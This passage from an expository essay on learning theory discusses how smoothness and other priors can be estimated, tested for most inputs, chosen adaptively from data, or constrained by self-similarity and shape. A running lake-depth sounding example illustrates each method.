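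Some engineers have built this asymmetry into their definitions. In *set-membership identification*, they model a machine by keeping every function consistent with the measurements, a limit on the noise and a smoothness bound. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) says that these assumptions can be tested only by checking whether the data invalidate them. It calls the assumptions "validated" if at least one function satisfies them and fits the data. In this sense, the soundings validate both $L = 0.1$ and $L = 10$.

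### What estimates of the steepest slope assume

Many engineering methods still need an upper bound on $L$, and a common way to get one is to multiply the steepest observed slope by a safety factor. Hansen, Jaumard and Lu (1992), in *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization*, studied this for algorithms that search for a function's best value, and gave a class of functions for which the search misses that value however large the factor is. If all five soundings had been 5 metres, for example, the steepest observed slope would have been zero, and multiplying it by any factor would still have given zero.

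A more refined method comes from Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*. They draw a fixed number of random slopes, record the largest, and repeat this many times. Under suitable conditions the recorded values approximately follow a reverse Weibull distribution, in which the probability that the largest slope is at most $s$ is

$$\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{u - s}{v}\right)^{w}\right] \quad \text{for } s \le u.$$

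This distribution has an upper limit of $u$, so fitting $u$, $v$ and $w$ to the recorded slopes gives an estimate of the maximum slope, which can be larger than any slope in the sample.

The extrapolation assumes that slopes near the maximum are common enough, and become rarer regularly enough, for the sample to show the pattern. Suppose a lake bed has slopes of at most 0.1 everywhere except in one narrow pit with vertical walls. Unless a sounding falls in the pit, all the recorded slopes come from the gentle part, and the fitted $u$ will be near 0.1.

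In *Topics in Lipschitz global optimisation*, the thesis that introduced the method, Zhang (1995) points out that estimating $L$ is itself a global optimisation problem, since it means finding the steepest slope. Zhang adds that global optimisation is insoluble without some regularity condition, the simplest being a smoothness bound. To be sure of finding the steepest slope, we would therefore need a bound on how fast the slope changes, which is a prior about second derivatives and no easier to verify than the original prior about the slope.

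Noise weakens even the lower bound. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for noise by subtracting the largest possible measurement errors from the difference in outputs and adding the largest possible position errors to the distance. If each sounding may be wrong by 0.25 metres and each position by 1 metre, the lower bound on the lake's steepest slope falls from $3/40 = 0.075$ to $2.5/42$, or about 0.06.

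The same paper argues that with enough data the estimate is probably close to the true $L$. It cites a rule that $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ random samples are enough to ensure, with probability $1 - \delta$, that the share of cases violating a fitted bound is less than $\varepsilon$. For a share of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 300 samples. But the rule limits only the share of cases that are steeper than the estimate, not how much steeper they are, so showing that the estimate is close to the true $L$ requires a further assumption.

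Other guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data. *Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) proves, under its assumptions, that a set-membership estimate converges to the true constant as the number of measurements goes to infinity. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) has a similar result for a method that adapts where it samples. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) assumes the function has some finite $L$ and rounds its estimate up to the next value on a preset grid. After a finite number of random measurements the estimate is high enough, but that number depends on the unknown function, so the user cannot tell when it has been reached.

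The number can also be enormous. To measure the steepest slope, we need two samples close to the place where it occurs, on opposite sides of it. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) limits the probability that $n$ random samples include no such pair to

$$3\exp\!\left(-n\,\kappa\,\delta^{2d-1}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of input quantities, $\delta$ is a tolerance and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on $d$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the power of $\delta$ is $10^{-1}$ for one quantity and $10^{-19}$ for ten. Leaving $\kappa$ aside, the ten-dimensional problem needs $10^{18}$ times as many samples for the same guarantee.

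In practice, engineers often assume the bound. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), which uses data to certify that networks of connected systems are stable, derives three of the four Lipschitz constants it needs mathematically. It proposes an estimate for the fourth, but notes that this converges only in the limit, and describes taking a valid upper bound as given or estimating one conservatively as "not overly restrictive". That may be reasonable for a machine whose physics is well understood, but the upper bound then comes from engineers' knowledge of physics rather than from the data.

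### Priors that need hold only for most inputs

Lemm gives a range, such as "every depth is between 0 and 15 metres", as one example of a prior that nobody can measure directly. Verifying it for every position would mean sounding every position. But suppose the surveyor from the previous section only needs to know that it holds for 99 per cent of the lake's surface. She sounds 299 positions at random and finds no depth outside the range.

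If 1 per cent or more of the surface were outside the range, each random sounding would have missed it with probability at most 0.99, and all 299 would have missed it with probability at most

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the surface falls outside the stated range. As with the held-out test, the total number of positions on the surface doesn't affect this result.

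She does not have to choose the range beforehand. If she takes the smallest and largest depths among 473 random soundings as its limits, the same kind of calculation shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of the surface has a depth outside it. Jha and Raskhodnikova use a result of this kind as the first stage of an algorithm in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*. That stage needs a number of measurements proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted share of exceptions.

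The spike is consistent with the surveyor's conclusion. With a million inputs, 299 random checks will almost certainly miss it, but it affects only one of them, and her conclusion allows for far more exceptions than that. Lemm's count and hers are both correct, and they differ because he requires the prior to hold everywhere. Someone who will use a prior for thousands of randomly drawn cases can usually tolerate a few failures, but someone about to dive at the 120-metre mark needs to know whether the prior holds there.

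### Testing smoothness with pairs

A smoothness bound is harder to check because we can only detect a violation by comparing measurements at two inputs. Whether we find one depends on which pairs we compare.

Suppose a function has an output at each of $n$ positions in a row, and we want to check that any two outputs differ by at most the distance between their positions. If the outputs alternate between 0 and 2, every pair of neighbours breaks this bound, and we would have to change about half the outputs to satisfy it. But no pair further apart breaks it, so if $n$ is a million, a random pair shows a violation with a probability of only two in a million. If instead the first half of the outputs are 0 and the second half are $n$, we would again have to change half the outputs, but only one pair of neighbours breaks the bound, where the outputs jump. Checking a few random pairs of neighbours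 would probably miss it, whereas a pair drawn at random from all positions would show a violation about half the time, because any pair with one position in each half breaks the bound.

The remedy is to check pairs at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to $n$. That is only about $\log_2 n$ distances, or 20 for a million positions.

Computer scientists call the study of such problems *property testing*. A function is *$\varepsilon$-far* from a property if it differs from every function with that property on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. A *tester* is a randomised algorithm that measures the function at inputs of its choice. It must accept a function that has the property and reject one that is $\varepsilon$-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. For any other function, it may give either answer. Many testers never reject a function that has the property, and running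 one of these three times reduces the chance of missing an $\varepsilon$-far function to at most 1 in 27.

Jha and Raskhodnikova introduced the testing of smoothness bounds. For inputs described by $d$ yes/no features, they take the distance between two inputs to be the number of features in which they differ, and scale the outputs so that $L = 1$. Outputs must be multiples of some step $\delta$ no larger than 1. Their algorithm has two stages:

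1. Estimate the spread $r$ of the outputs from random inputs, as in the range check above. Two inputs differ in at most $d$ features, so if $r$ exceeds $d$, reject.
2. Draw $2dr/(\delta\varepsilon)$ random pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one feature. If the outputs of any pair differ by more than 1, reject, and otherwise accept.

With 40 features, outputs of 0, 1 or 2, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second stage checks at most 16,000 pairs, although there are about a trillion inputs.

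To show that this works, Jha and Raskhodnikova prove that a function with few bad pairs can be made smooth by changing few outputs. They go through the features one at a time, and whenever a pair that differs in that feature breaks the bound, they move its two outputs towards their average. Repairing one feature may create new bad pairs in another, but they show that it never increases the total amount by which pairs in any other feature exceed the bound. A function that needs many changes must therefore have many bad pairs, so random checks will probably find one.

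Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012), in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, lowered the count and removed its dependence on the step and spread of the outputs. They also covered inputs made up of $d$ quantities with $n$ levels each. Blais, Raskhodnikova and Yaroslavtsev used communication complexity to prove lower bounds for these inputs. The table gives the number of measurements up to a constant factor.

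| Inputs | Tester | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ positions in a row | Jha and Raskhodnikova | $(\log n)/\varepsilon$ |
| $d$ yes/no features | Jha and Raskhodnikova | $d \cdot \min(d, r)/(\delta\varepsilon)$ |
| $d$ yes/no features | Chakrabarty and Seshadhri | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| $d$ quantities with $n$ levels | Chakrabarty and Seshadhri | $(d \log n)/\varepsilon$ |

Ten quantities with 1,000 levels each give $10^{30}$ inputs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last formula gives about 10,000 measurements, times the constant. Predicting to within 0.1 under a known smoothness bound took almost 10 million measurements in ten dimensions. So in high dimensions, verifying that a smoothness bound holds for most inputs can take far fewer measurements than making accurate predictions from it, which is nearly the opposite of what one would conclude from Lemm's count.

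One serious limitation is that an approximately true bound is less useful than a true one. If 1 per cent of inputs are exceptions, about ten of 1,000 random training cases will be too, and just one can shift the overlap of the Lipschitz intervals or leave it empty. The learner then needs a method that tolerates some bad cases. The tester has a similar problem, because it may reject a function with only a few exceptions. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) gives a tester that tolerates them, but the number of measurements it needs for $d$ yes/no features grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt d}$ instead of $d$. For a single input quantity, *Active Local Learning* (2020) estimates how closely the best function with a given $L$ fits. The number of outputs it measures does not depend on $L$, but grows slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon^6$,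 where $\varepsilon$ is here the accuracy of the estimate.

The other limitation is that the tester must be able to choose the inputs. A surveyor can row to any two neighbouring positions, but a doctor can't choose to see two patients who differ in exactly one symptom. If 1,000 patients have random combinations of 40 yes/no symptoms, the chance that at least one pair of patients differs in exactly one symptom is about 1 in 55,000. Real symptoms are not that random, but the doctor is still limited to the pairs that occur among the patients.

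Property testing suits computer programs best, because anyone can run them on any input. Even so, Jha and Raskhodnikova note that there is no general algorithm for deciding exactly whether a program satisfies a given smoothness bound. For functions on finite sets of inputs, given as logic circuits, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. In such cases we already have a full description of the function, and the obstacle is computation rather than measurement.

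### Learners that test their own assumptions

A learner may not need its whole prior to be true. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) develops this idea for assumptions about the input distribution. Its main example is learning a *halfspace*, a rule that divides the inputs with a flat boundary and labels each side, when some unknown share of the labels is wrong. The learner aims for an error rate within $\varepsilon$ of the best halfspace's. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that does this for every input distribution, but much faster algorithms are known for inputs that follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions.

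No finite sample can confirm that assumption in the usual strict sense. Someone could draw $10^{24}$ points from the normal distribution, list them, and from then on pick inputs at random from the list. A learner who saw a million of these inputs would almost certainly see no repeats and could not tell them from normal ones. Yet the two distributions are as different as possible, because the normal distribution gives the listed points a total probability of zero.

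Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore test only what the learner uses. Their tester computes the sample's low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, and compares them with those of the normal distribution. They prove that if these moments match closely enough, low-degree polynomials approximate every halfspace well, which is all the learning algorithm needs. Inputs from the list will normally pass this test, which is acceptable because the learner works on them too.

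Such a combination of tester and learner must meet two requirements. If the assumption is true, the tester must be likely to accept. Whatever the distribution, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's result misses its guarantee. The user can then trust the result after a pass, without finding out whether the inputs are normally distributed.

The time it takes to verify a prior depends on what the learner uses it for. For halfspaces, testing adds little. Testing and learning together take time of about $d^{1/\varepsilon^4}$, and follow-up work reduced the exponent to about $1/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the best known learner without a test. These results are theoretical, since the exponent is still on the order of 100 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For other classes, testing adds far more. One example is the class of monotone functions of $d$ yes/no features, whose output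 never falls when a feature changes from no to yes. If all combinations of features are equally likely, an algorithm can learn these functions in time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt d}$. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any learner that also tests this assumption needs time that grows exponentially in $d$ itself.

Later work has applied the approach to more assumptions. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) lists tests for the distribution of inputs, noise in the labels and a shift between the training and test distributions. It calls algorithms that use such tests "self-certifying". They may return no answer, but only when their assumptions are violated. Its companion, *Testable Testing* (2026), extends the idea to property testing, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) extends it to learners that choose which inputs to measure.

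Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester doesn't use the labels, so it checks a prior about which inputs occur, not one about how the outputs at different inputs are related. Its guarantee is relative to the best halfspace, which may be poor. It also assumes that the sample consists of independent draws from one distribution. Within those limits, the learner can safely rely on an assumption nobody could verify, because the tester verifies a weaker one that is enough for the guarantee.

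### A few parameters for all cases

Lemm counts the links between inputs as separate facts, each needing its own check. One can reply that in many problems a few numbers determine all the cases, and a few measurements are enough to find those numbers. If the lake bed is a parabola, three soundings fix the depth at every position.

In the rower's data, the parabola through the soundings at 20, 100 and 180 metres gives depths of about 6.1 metres at the 60-metre mark and 5.6 metres at the 140-metre mark. The rower measured 6 and 5. The bed is therefore not exactly a parabola, but it might be within a metre of one everywhere. Verifying that would take 198 soundings, one at each position not used in the fit. In general, a rule with $k$ parameters for $N$ inputs leaves $N - k$ inputs at which it could fail. Finding the parameters takes few measurements, but the claim that the rule holds for every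 input is also a prior, and verifying it takes as many measurements as verifying any other.

Again, it takes far fewer measurements to verify the claim for most inputs than for all of them. If 299 randomly chosen depths all lie within a metre of the parabola, then at 95 per cent confidence the parabola is wrong by more than a metre at fewer than 1 per cent of positions. But this is a held-out test of the parabola, and it does not depend on how anyone arrived at the curve.

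Lemm considers a version of the reply in which the prior is a Gaussian process with a constant mean and one adjustable number, which controls smoothness. He objects that this prior favours functions close to a constant, and that nothing makes a constant the natural reference. We could just as well use the wavy term from the discussion of Goodman as the reference and assume that what remains is smooth. The soundings would look the same, but the prediction for the 120-metre mark would be about 10 metres deeper. So even a prior with one adjustable number includes a whole function that somebody had to choose. Lemm also warns that methods with few parameters often impose restrictions that are hard to relate to what anyone knows.

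In physics, a few numbers can govern very many cases. For example, a pendulum's length and the strength of gravity determine how fast it swings. In 1672 the French astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne, near the equator, and found that it lost about two and a half minutes a day, because gravity is weaker there. Lemm remarks that a general law assumes that every relevant variable it does not mention stays the same, and that verifying this assumption is part of measuring the prior. Here the unmentioned variable was latitude. One clock in Cayenne was enough to refute the assumption that gravity is equally strong everywhere, which could not have been refuted by using more clocks in Paris.

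## Estimating smoothness from the same data

Few people verify a smoothness prior before using it. Most try several degrees of smoothness and keep the one that best suits the training cases. This often works well, and for some methods mathematicians have proved that the predictions are almost as good as if someone had known the right smoothness in advance. Estimating the size of the remaining error from the same data is much harder, and in general it is impossible without a further assumption.

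### Cross-validation and marginal likelihood

Suppose the rower crosses another part of the lake and measures depths of 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 6 metres at points 20 metres apart. As before, someone who knows the region expects about 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The prior is a Gaussian process in which the correlation between two depths is $\rho$ at a distance of 20 metres, $\rho^2$ at 40 metres, and so on. Nobody knows $\rho$, and we can't determine it from how well the most probable curve fits the measurements, because for every $\rho$ below 1 that curve passes exactly through all six.

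Cross-validation, which scientist A used in the no-free-lunch example, settles it by leaving soundings out:

1. Pick a candidate, say $\rho = 0.8$.
2. Leave out one sounding and predict it from the others. Under this prior only the nearest sounding on each side matters. The predicted deviation from 5 metres is $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$ times the sum of the two neighbours' deviations, or $\rho$ times the single neighbour's deviation at either end. The second sounding has neighbours of 2 and 5 metres, which deviate by −3 and 0, so the prediction is $5 - 0.488 \times 3 \approx 3.5$ metres. The rower measured 3, so the squared error is about 0.29.
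3. Do this for each of the six soundings and average the squared errors.
4. Repeat for other candidates and keep the one with the lowest average.

The other procedure uses the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability density that a prior assigns to the whole set of measurements:

1. Pick a candidate for $\rho$.
2. Go through the soundings in order and compute the density of each one given those before it. After the first sounding of 2 metres, $\rho = 0.8$ gives the second depth a mean of 2.6 metres and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the density at the measured 3 metres is 0.31. For $\rho = 0$ it is 0.12, and for $\rho = 0.99$ it is 0.004.
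3. Multiply the six densities.
4. Repeat for other candidates and keep the one with the largest product.

| Candidate $\rho$ | Average squared error on left-out soundings | Marginal likelihood, relative to $\rho = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | $2.5 \times 10^{-17}$ |

Both procedures reject $\rho = 0$, the factorial prior, but they disagree about 0.99. Moving from 0.8 to 0.99 hardly changes the predicted depths. It greatly changes the margin of error, which for a left-out sounding between two others shrinks from a standard deviation of 0.94 metres to 0.20. Some of the actual errors are about a metre. Cross-validation with squared errors ignores the margin, so here it picks a prior that predicts well and is far too confident. (Scoring each left-out sounding by its density instead of its squared error would avoid this.)

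Both procedures choose $\rho = 0$ for the rower's original five soundings, which were 40 metres apart, if we keep the same mean and standard deviation and don't allow negative values of $\rho$. This is the only one of these priors under which soundings are useless for predicting other depths. The evidence for it is weak, because five soundings are too few to determine $\rho$. The marginal likelihood at $\rho = 0$ is only about 1.5 times that at $\rho = 0.5$.

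The procedures can also choose only among the listed priors, which all have the same $\rho$ along the whole lake. If the bed is gentle where the rower measured and jagged elsewhere, the chosen value will be wrong for the jagged part. Without some assumption linking the measured part of the bed to the rest, cross-validation does no better on average than anti-cross-validation.

### Nemenman and Bialek's simulations

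In *Learning continuous distributions*, Nemenman and Bialek tried the second procedure on a harder problem, estimating an entire probability distribution from samples. They used the kind of prior that Bialek, Callan and Strong had proposed, which penalises the squared slope of the logarithm of the density. The *smoothness scale* $\ell$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If $\ell$ is small, the estimated curve can fit the samples closely. But the prior then spreads its probability over a vast number of wiggly curves, so the ones that fit get little of it. This reduces the total probability of the data, and physicists and statisticians call the reduction the *Occam factor*. If $\ell$ is large, the prior concentrates on a few gentle curves, which may fit badly. The total probability of the data is highest at some intermediate $\ell$, so maximising it determines $\ell$ without a separate penalty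 for complexity.

In the simulations, Nemenman and Bialek drew a random density, generated up to 100,000 samples from it, and measured the estimate's error using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. When the learner used the prior that had produced the density, the average error over 500 runs fell roughly as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of samples, as theory predicts. When the true scale was 0.4 or 0.05 and the learner used 0.2, the error fell at about the same rate and was only slightly larger.

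A wrong assumption about the type of smoothness did more harm. For densities from a prior that penalises second derivatives instead of slopes, the error with a fixed $\ell$ still fell as about $N^{-0.49}$, although the right prior would have given $N^{-0.75}$. Choosing $\ell$ from each set of samples removed much of this difference. Nemenman and Bialek's formulas imply that the error in this case falls as about $N^{-2/3}$, and for sufficiently rough densities at the same rate as under the right prior. The simulations agreed with these predictions, but Nemenman and Bialek warned that they could do only single runs for this part, with no averaging.

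They also found that a prior can help without being strictly true. Each density in the first simulations had about 2,000 adjustable numbers, too many to estimate one by one from 1,000 samples. The smoothness prior, which modelled the density as a general smooth curve, gave a good fit from the same samples.

### What knowing the smoothness is worth

We judge such methods against how well a learner could do if it knew the smoothness. The measurements are now noisy, like readings from a cheap echo sounder, so the learner has to average several of them.

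For $\beta$ up to 1, a function is *β-smooth* if its outputs at inputs a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $L r^\beta$. The smoothness bound used so far is the case $\beta = 1$. For $\beta$ between 1 and 2, the slope must satisfy a similar bound with exponent $\beta - 1$, and larger values of $\beta$ constrain higher derivatives in the same way.

We can estimate the function at a point by averaging the readings in a window of width $w$ around it. This causes two errors. The function may change within the window by about $w^\beta$, which contributes $w^{2\beta}$ to the squared error. (For $\beta$ above 1 this requires a suitably weighted average.) The noise contributes about $1/(nw^d)$, because with $n$ readings spread over $d$ dimensions the window contains about $nw^d$ of them. A wider window increases the first error and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest, up to a constant factor,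 when they are equal, which requires $w = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ and gives a squared error of about

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

*Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness* (Aronow and Lopatto, 2026) traces this rate to classical work by Charles Stone. The rate is *minimax*, meaning that no method's worst-case error over all β-smooth functions shrinks faster.

With $\beta = 1$ and one input quantity, the squared error falls as $n^{-2/3}$, so halving it takes $2^{3/2} \approx 2.8$ times as many measurements. With ten quantities it falls as $n^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes $2^6 = 64$ times as many. If the function has $\beta = 2$, halving the error with ten quantities takes only about 11 times as many measurements. Extra smoothness can therefore greatly reduce the amount of additional data needed, but the best window depends on $\beta$, which is normally unknown.

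### Lepski's method

The mathematician Oleg Lepski found a way to choose the window from the data. Suppose an echo sounder takes four readings per metre along the lake, each with a noise of 1 metre (one standard deviation), and we want the depth at the 120-metre mark. We average over windows of increasing width:

| Width of window | Readings | Average depth | Standard error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
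| 1 m | 4 | 6.3 m | 0.5 m |
| 4 m | 16 | 5.9 m | 0.25 m |
| 16 m | 64 | 5.8 m | 0.125 m |
| 64 m | 256 | 4.1 m | 0.0625 m |

The rule is to choose the widest window whose average differs from that of every narrower window by no more than, say, three standard errors of the narrower one. The 16-metre window qualifies because its average is 0.5 metres from that of the narrowest window, where the limit is 1.5, and 0.1 metres from that of the next, where the limit is 0.75. The 64-metre window fails because its average is 1.7 metres from that of the 16-metre window, where the limit is 0.375. Noise would hardly ever cause such a large difference, so the 64-metre window must have averaged over real changes in depth. The estimate is therefore the 16-metre window's average, 5.8 metres.

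The rule never uses $\beta$. While the error from real changes in depth is small compared with the noise, the averages agree and the window can grow. Once that error clearly exceeds the noise, the averages disagree and the window stops growing. Its final width is therefore close to the one at which the two errors are equal, which is the width someone who knew $\beta$ would have chosen. For an estimate at a single point, not knowing $\beta$ usually increases the error by a factor that grows only like the logarithm of $n$.

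*Optimal pointwise adaptive methods in nonparametric estimation* (Lepski and Spokoiny, 1997) proved that choosing the window from the data in this general way is asymptotically optimal at a given point. *Confidence bands in density estimation* (Giné and Nickl, 2010) applied Lepski's rule to an entire curve by comparing whole estimates by the largest difference between them. The largest error anywhere on the curve then shrinks at the best possible rate for every $\beta$ up to a chosen limit. Methods with this property are called *adaptive estimators*.

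A simple form of cross-validation also works. Aronow and Lopatto fit a finite family of estimators to one block of data and use a second block to choose among them. They prove that the expected squared error is within a constant factor of $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for every $\beta$ in a given range. Their proof assumes that the function's smoothness lies in that range, which is still a prior, but a far weaker one than knowing $\beta$.

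This partly answers Lemm. Someone who uses an adaptive estimator has not, strictly speaking, measured how smooth the lake bed is, but still gets nearly the full benefit if it is smooth.

### Why the error remains unknown

A diver may want a *confidence band* as well as a good estimate. The band gives an interval of depths at every position, computed from the data, so that the whole lake bed lies inside with 95 per cent probability. It is *honest* if that probability holds for every function under consideration once the sample reaches some known size. Ideally, the band would also be narrow whenever the bed is smooth.

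The width of a confidence band that is honest for functions of a lower smoothness $r$ cannot shrink at the faster rate that a higher smoothness $s$ would allow, even when the true function has smoothness $s$. *On nonparametric confidence intervals* (Low, 1997) proved the corresponding result for intervals at a single point, and *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) set out the version for bands. For bands with $r = 1/2$, $s = 2$ and a million measurements, the two rates differ by a factor of about five (ignoring constants), and the factor grows without limit as data accumulate.

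The proof uses a small bump at an unknown place. If the lake is divided into 100 stretches of 2 metres, with 100 readings in each and noise of 1 metre as before, the average for each stretch has a standard error of 0.1 metres. A bed that rises by 0.15 metres in a single stretch is then hard to tell from a flat one. On a flat bed, noise alone makes about seven of the 100 averages too shallow by 0.15 metres or more, so one more such average does not stand out.

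Suppose a procedure gives a band that, on a flat bed, is narrower than 0.15 metres everywhere and contains the bed 95 per cent of the time. A band that narrow cannot contain both the flat bed and a bumped one, so when the bed is flat, the band contains any of the 100 bumped beds at most 5 per cent of the time. Adding a bump in a random stretch changes the probability of any event by less than 15 percentage points, because the data look so similar. The band therefore contains the actual bumped bed less than 20 per cent of the time. If the functions under consideration include such bumps, an honest 95 per cent band must be wide on the flat bed too.

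The bump, unlike the spike in the discussion of verification, lies where the sounder took 100 readings, but the noise hid it. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) adapts Hoffmann and Nickl's proofs for probability densities to measurements at fixed positions like these.

An adaptive estimator avoids this difficulty because, unlike the band, it does not have to determine whether the bed has a bump or is flat. If it misses the bump, its error is 0.15 metres, about as good as any method can guarantee for beds that may have bumps. If the bed is flat, its error is smaller. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive nonparametric confidence sets*, remarked that an adaptive estimator "does not reveal which model it adapts to".

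Hoffmann and Nickl show that the impossibility disappears if we drop the honesty requirement. A band of the ideal width can then contain each fixed function with the required probability once the sample is large enough. But how large depends on the unknown function, so someone with 10,000 readings cannot tell whether they have enough.

Bayesian methods do not avoid the problem. The rower could choose $\rho$ by marginal likelihood and report the Gaussian process's margin of error at every position. That margin is correct on average over lake beds drawn from the prior, but it need not be correct for this lake. According to *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024), adaptive confidence sets do not exist in general, for reasons unrelated to Bayesian procedures. Two possible degrees of smoothness are enough to rule out adaptive confidence bands.

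### Certifying the average error

The held-out test of the surveyor's chart relied on exact soundings. With noisy readings, the deviations from the chart also contain the noise, which can be much larger than the error we want to measure. To remove it, we can take two separate groups of readings in each stretch of the lake and compute each group's average deviation from the chart. The noise in the two groups is independent, so the expected product of the two averages equals the square of the true deviation. The sum of these products over all the stretches estimates the total squared error.

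Aronow and Lopatto use a refined version of this idea to build honest sets around an adaptive estimate. The sets have the ideal size if the smoothness is known to lie within a factor of two, for example between 1 and 2. The range is limited because the estimate of the error is imprecise. If the function may be as rough as $r$, the method can confirm errors only down to about $n^{-2r/(4r+d)}$, which is the error achievable for a function of smoothness $2r$. For smoother functions, the estimator's error is too small to confirm from the data.

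The range is narrower when the data are less informative. Khan and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Nonparametric Density Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, study samples in which people protect their privacy by randomising their answers before handing them over. Randomising slows the estimation of the distribution, but it slows the detection of roughness more, and the permitted factor falls from 2 to 4/3. Both results also assume a known limit on the overall size of the irregularities, and they bound only the average error, not the error at a particular position.

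### Self-similar functions

Giné and Nickl obtained honest bands that are nearly as narrow as the smoothness allows by excluding functions like the flat bed with a bump. Let $f_w$ be the function $f$ after averaging over windows of width $w$. If $f$ is β-smooth, the largest difference between $f_w$ and $f$ is at most some constant times $w^\beta$. Their condition adds a lower limit:

$$b_1 w^\beta \;\le\; \max_x |f_w(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; b_2 w^\beta$$

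for windows of width 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, from some width downwards. Functions that satisfy this are *self-similar*, because they are about as rough at small scales as one would expect from large scales.

A ridge whose sides slope at 1 metre per metre meets the condition with $\beta = 1$, since averaging over any width $w$ lowers its crest by $w/4$. But for the flat bed with a steep-sided bump 2 metres wide, the largest difference with a 50-metre window is only about 0.15 metres, or $0.003w$, so the bed looks much smoother at that scale than it is.

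Bull (2011) calls such functions "deceptive" in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*. The error of an estimate depends on the function's roughness at small scales, which is hidden by noise. If the function is self-similar, we can measure its roughness at larger scales, where there are enough readings to average out the noise, and extrapolate to smaller ones. The confidence band then includes a margin for the extrapolated roughness.

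This extrapolation is a prior. It concerns scales that the data do not resolve, and as the bump example showed, readings cannot confirm it. We also need a value for the constant $b_1$. A value of 0.25 would allow the ridge but exclude the bump, and a value below about 0.003 would allow both.

Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, proved that this choice affects the result however much data there is. If $\varepsilon$ is roughly the ratio of $b_1$ to $b_2$, any band that adapts to unknown smoothness must be wider than the ideal one by a factor proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(2\beta+1)}$. For $\beta = 1$, lowering $b_1$ from 0.25 to 0.003 makes the band more than four times as wide. $\varepsilon$ cannot be chosen from the data, because a band that allows for a small value is equally wide when the true function would have satisfied a larger one.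 Armstrong contrasts this with confidence intervals for a mean, which also need an assumption, about rare large values, but whose width no longer depends on the constant in that assumption once there is enough data.

Several arguments suggest that the excluded functions hardly matter. Giné and Nickl show that those violating the lower limit for every positive $b_1$ form a topologically small set. This is weak reassurance, because a topologically small set can still have probability 1, as some did in the no-free-lunch results. Hoffmann and Nickl, and separately Bull, therefore also consider random functions made by adding up waves of every scale with independent random heights. Such a function is self-similar with probability 1. Nemenman and Bialek generated their densities in much the same way, so their simulations probably contained few or no deceptive cases. But independent heights at every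 scale are also an assumption, and a lake with a single sunken boat doesn't satisfy it.

Bull suggests setting the constants from knowledge of the subject or by convention, as people do with the 95 per cent level. Giné and Nickl advise against using their bands in practice without first thoroughly studying how the bands perform on samples of realistic size.

### Replacing smoothness by shape

Low had already noted that adaptation is possible for some functions with a restricted shape. If we know that the bed only descends away from the shore, the average depth over any window ending at a given position is at most the depth there, and the average over any window beginning there is at least that depth. Each window gives a valid limit once we allow for noise, and we can use the tightest limits. On a nearly level stretch, these come from wide windows, whose averages have little noise, so the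 band becomes narrow without anyone specifying $\beta$ or $b_1$.

*Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-restricted Regression in Multidimensions* (2024) extends such bands to several inputs, for functions that only rise in each input and for convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere. *Adaptive confidence bands for a continuous treatment effect curve under shape constraints* (2026) constructs them for the effect of a treatment at different doses. A pharmacologist may have good biological reasons to believe that a larger dose never has a smaller effect, and these are easier to find than reasons for a particular value of $b_1$. Noisy readings can refute this belief but cannot confirm it, as with a smoothness bound.

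## Learning a prior from other tasks

Cross-validation, Lepski's method and honest confidence bands all rely on measurements of a single function. But many learning problems belong to a series. A rower may have surveyed thirty other lakes in the region, and a spam filter for a new customer resembles the filters for earlier customers. Each problem in the series is a *task*, with its own unknown function and its own training cases. Earlier tasks show what functions of this kind tend to be like, so we can estimate a prior from them and use it on the next task.

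### Bags of marbles

Suppose someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that each contains only black marbles or only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. Most people would be almost certain that the next marble will be black too. Laplace's rule, applied to the new bag alone, gives a probability of only 2/3.

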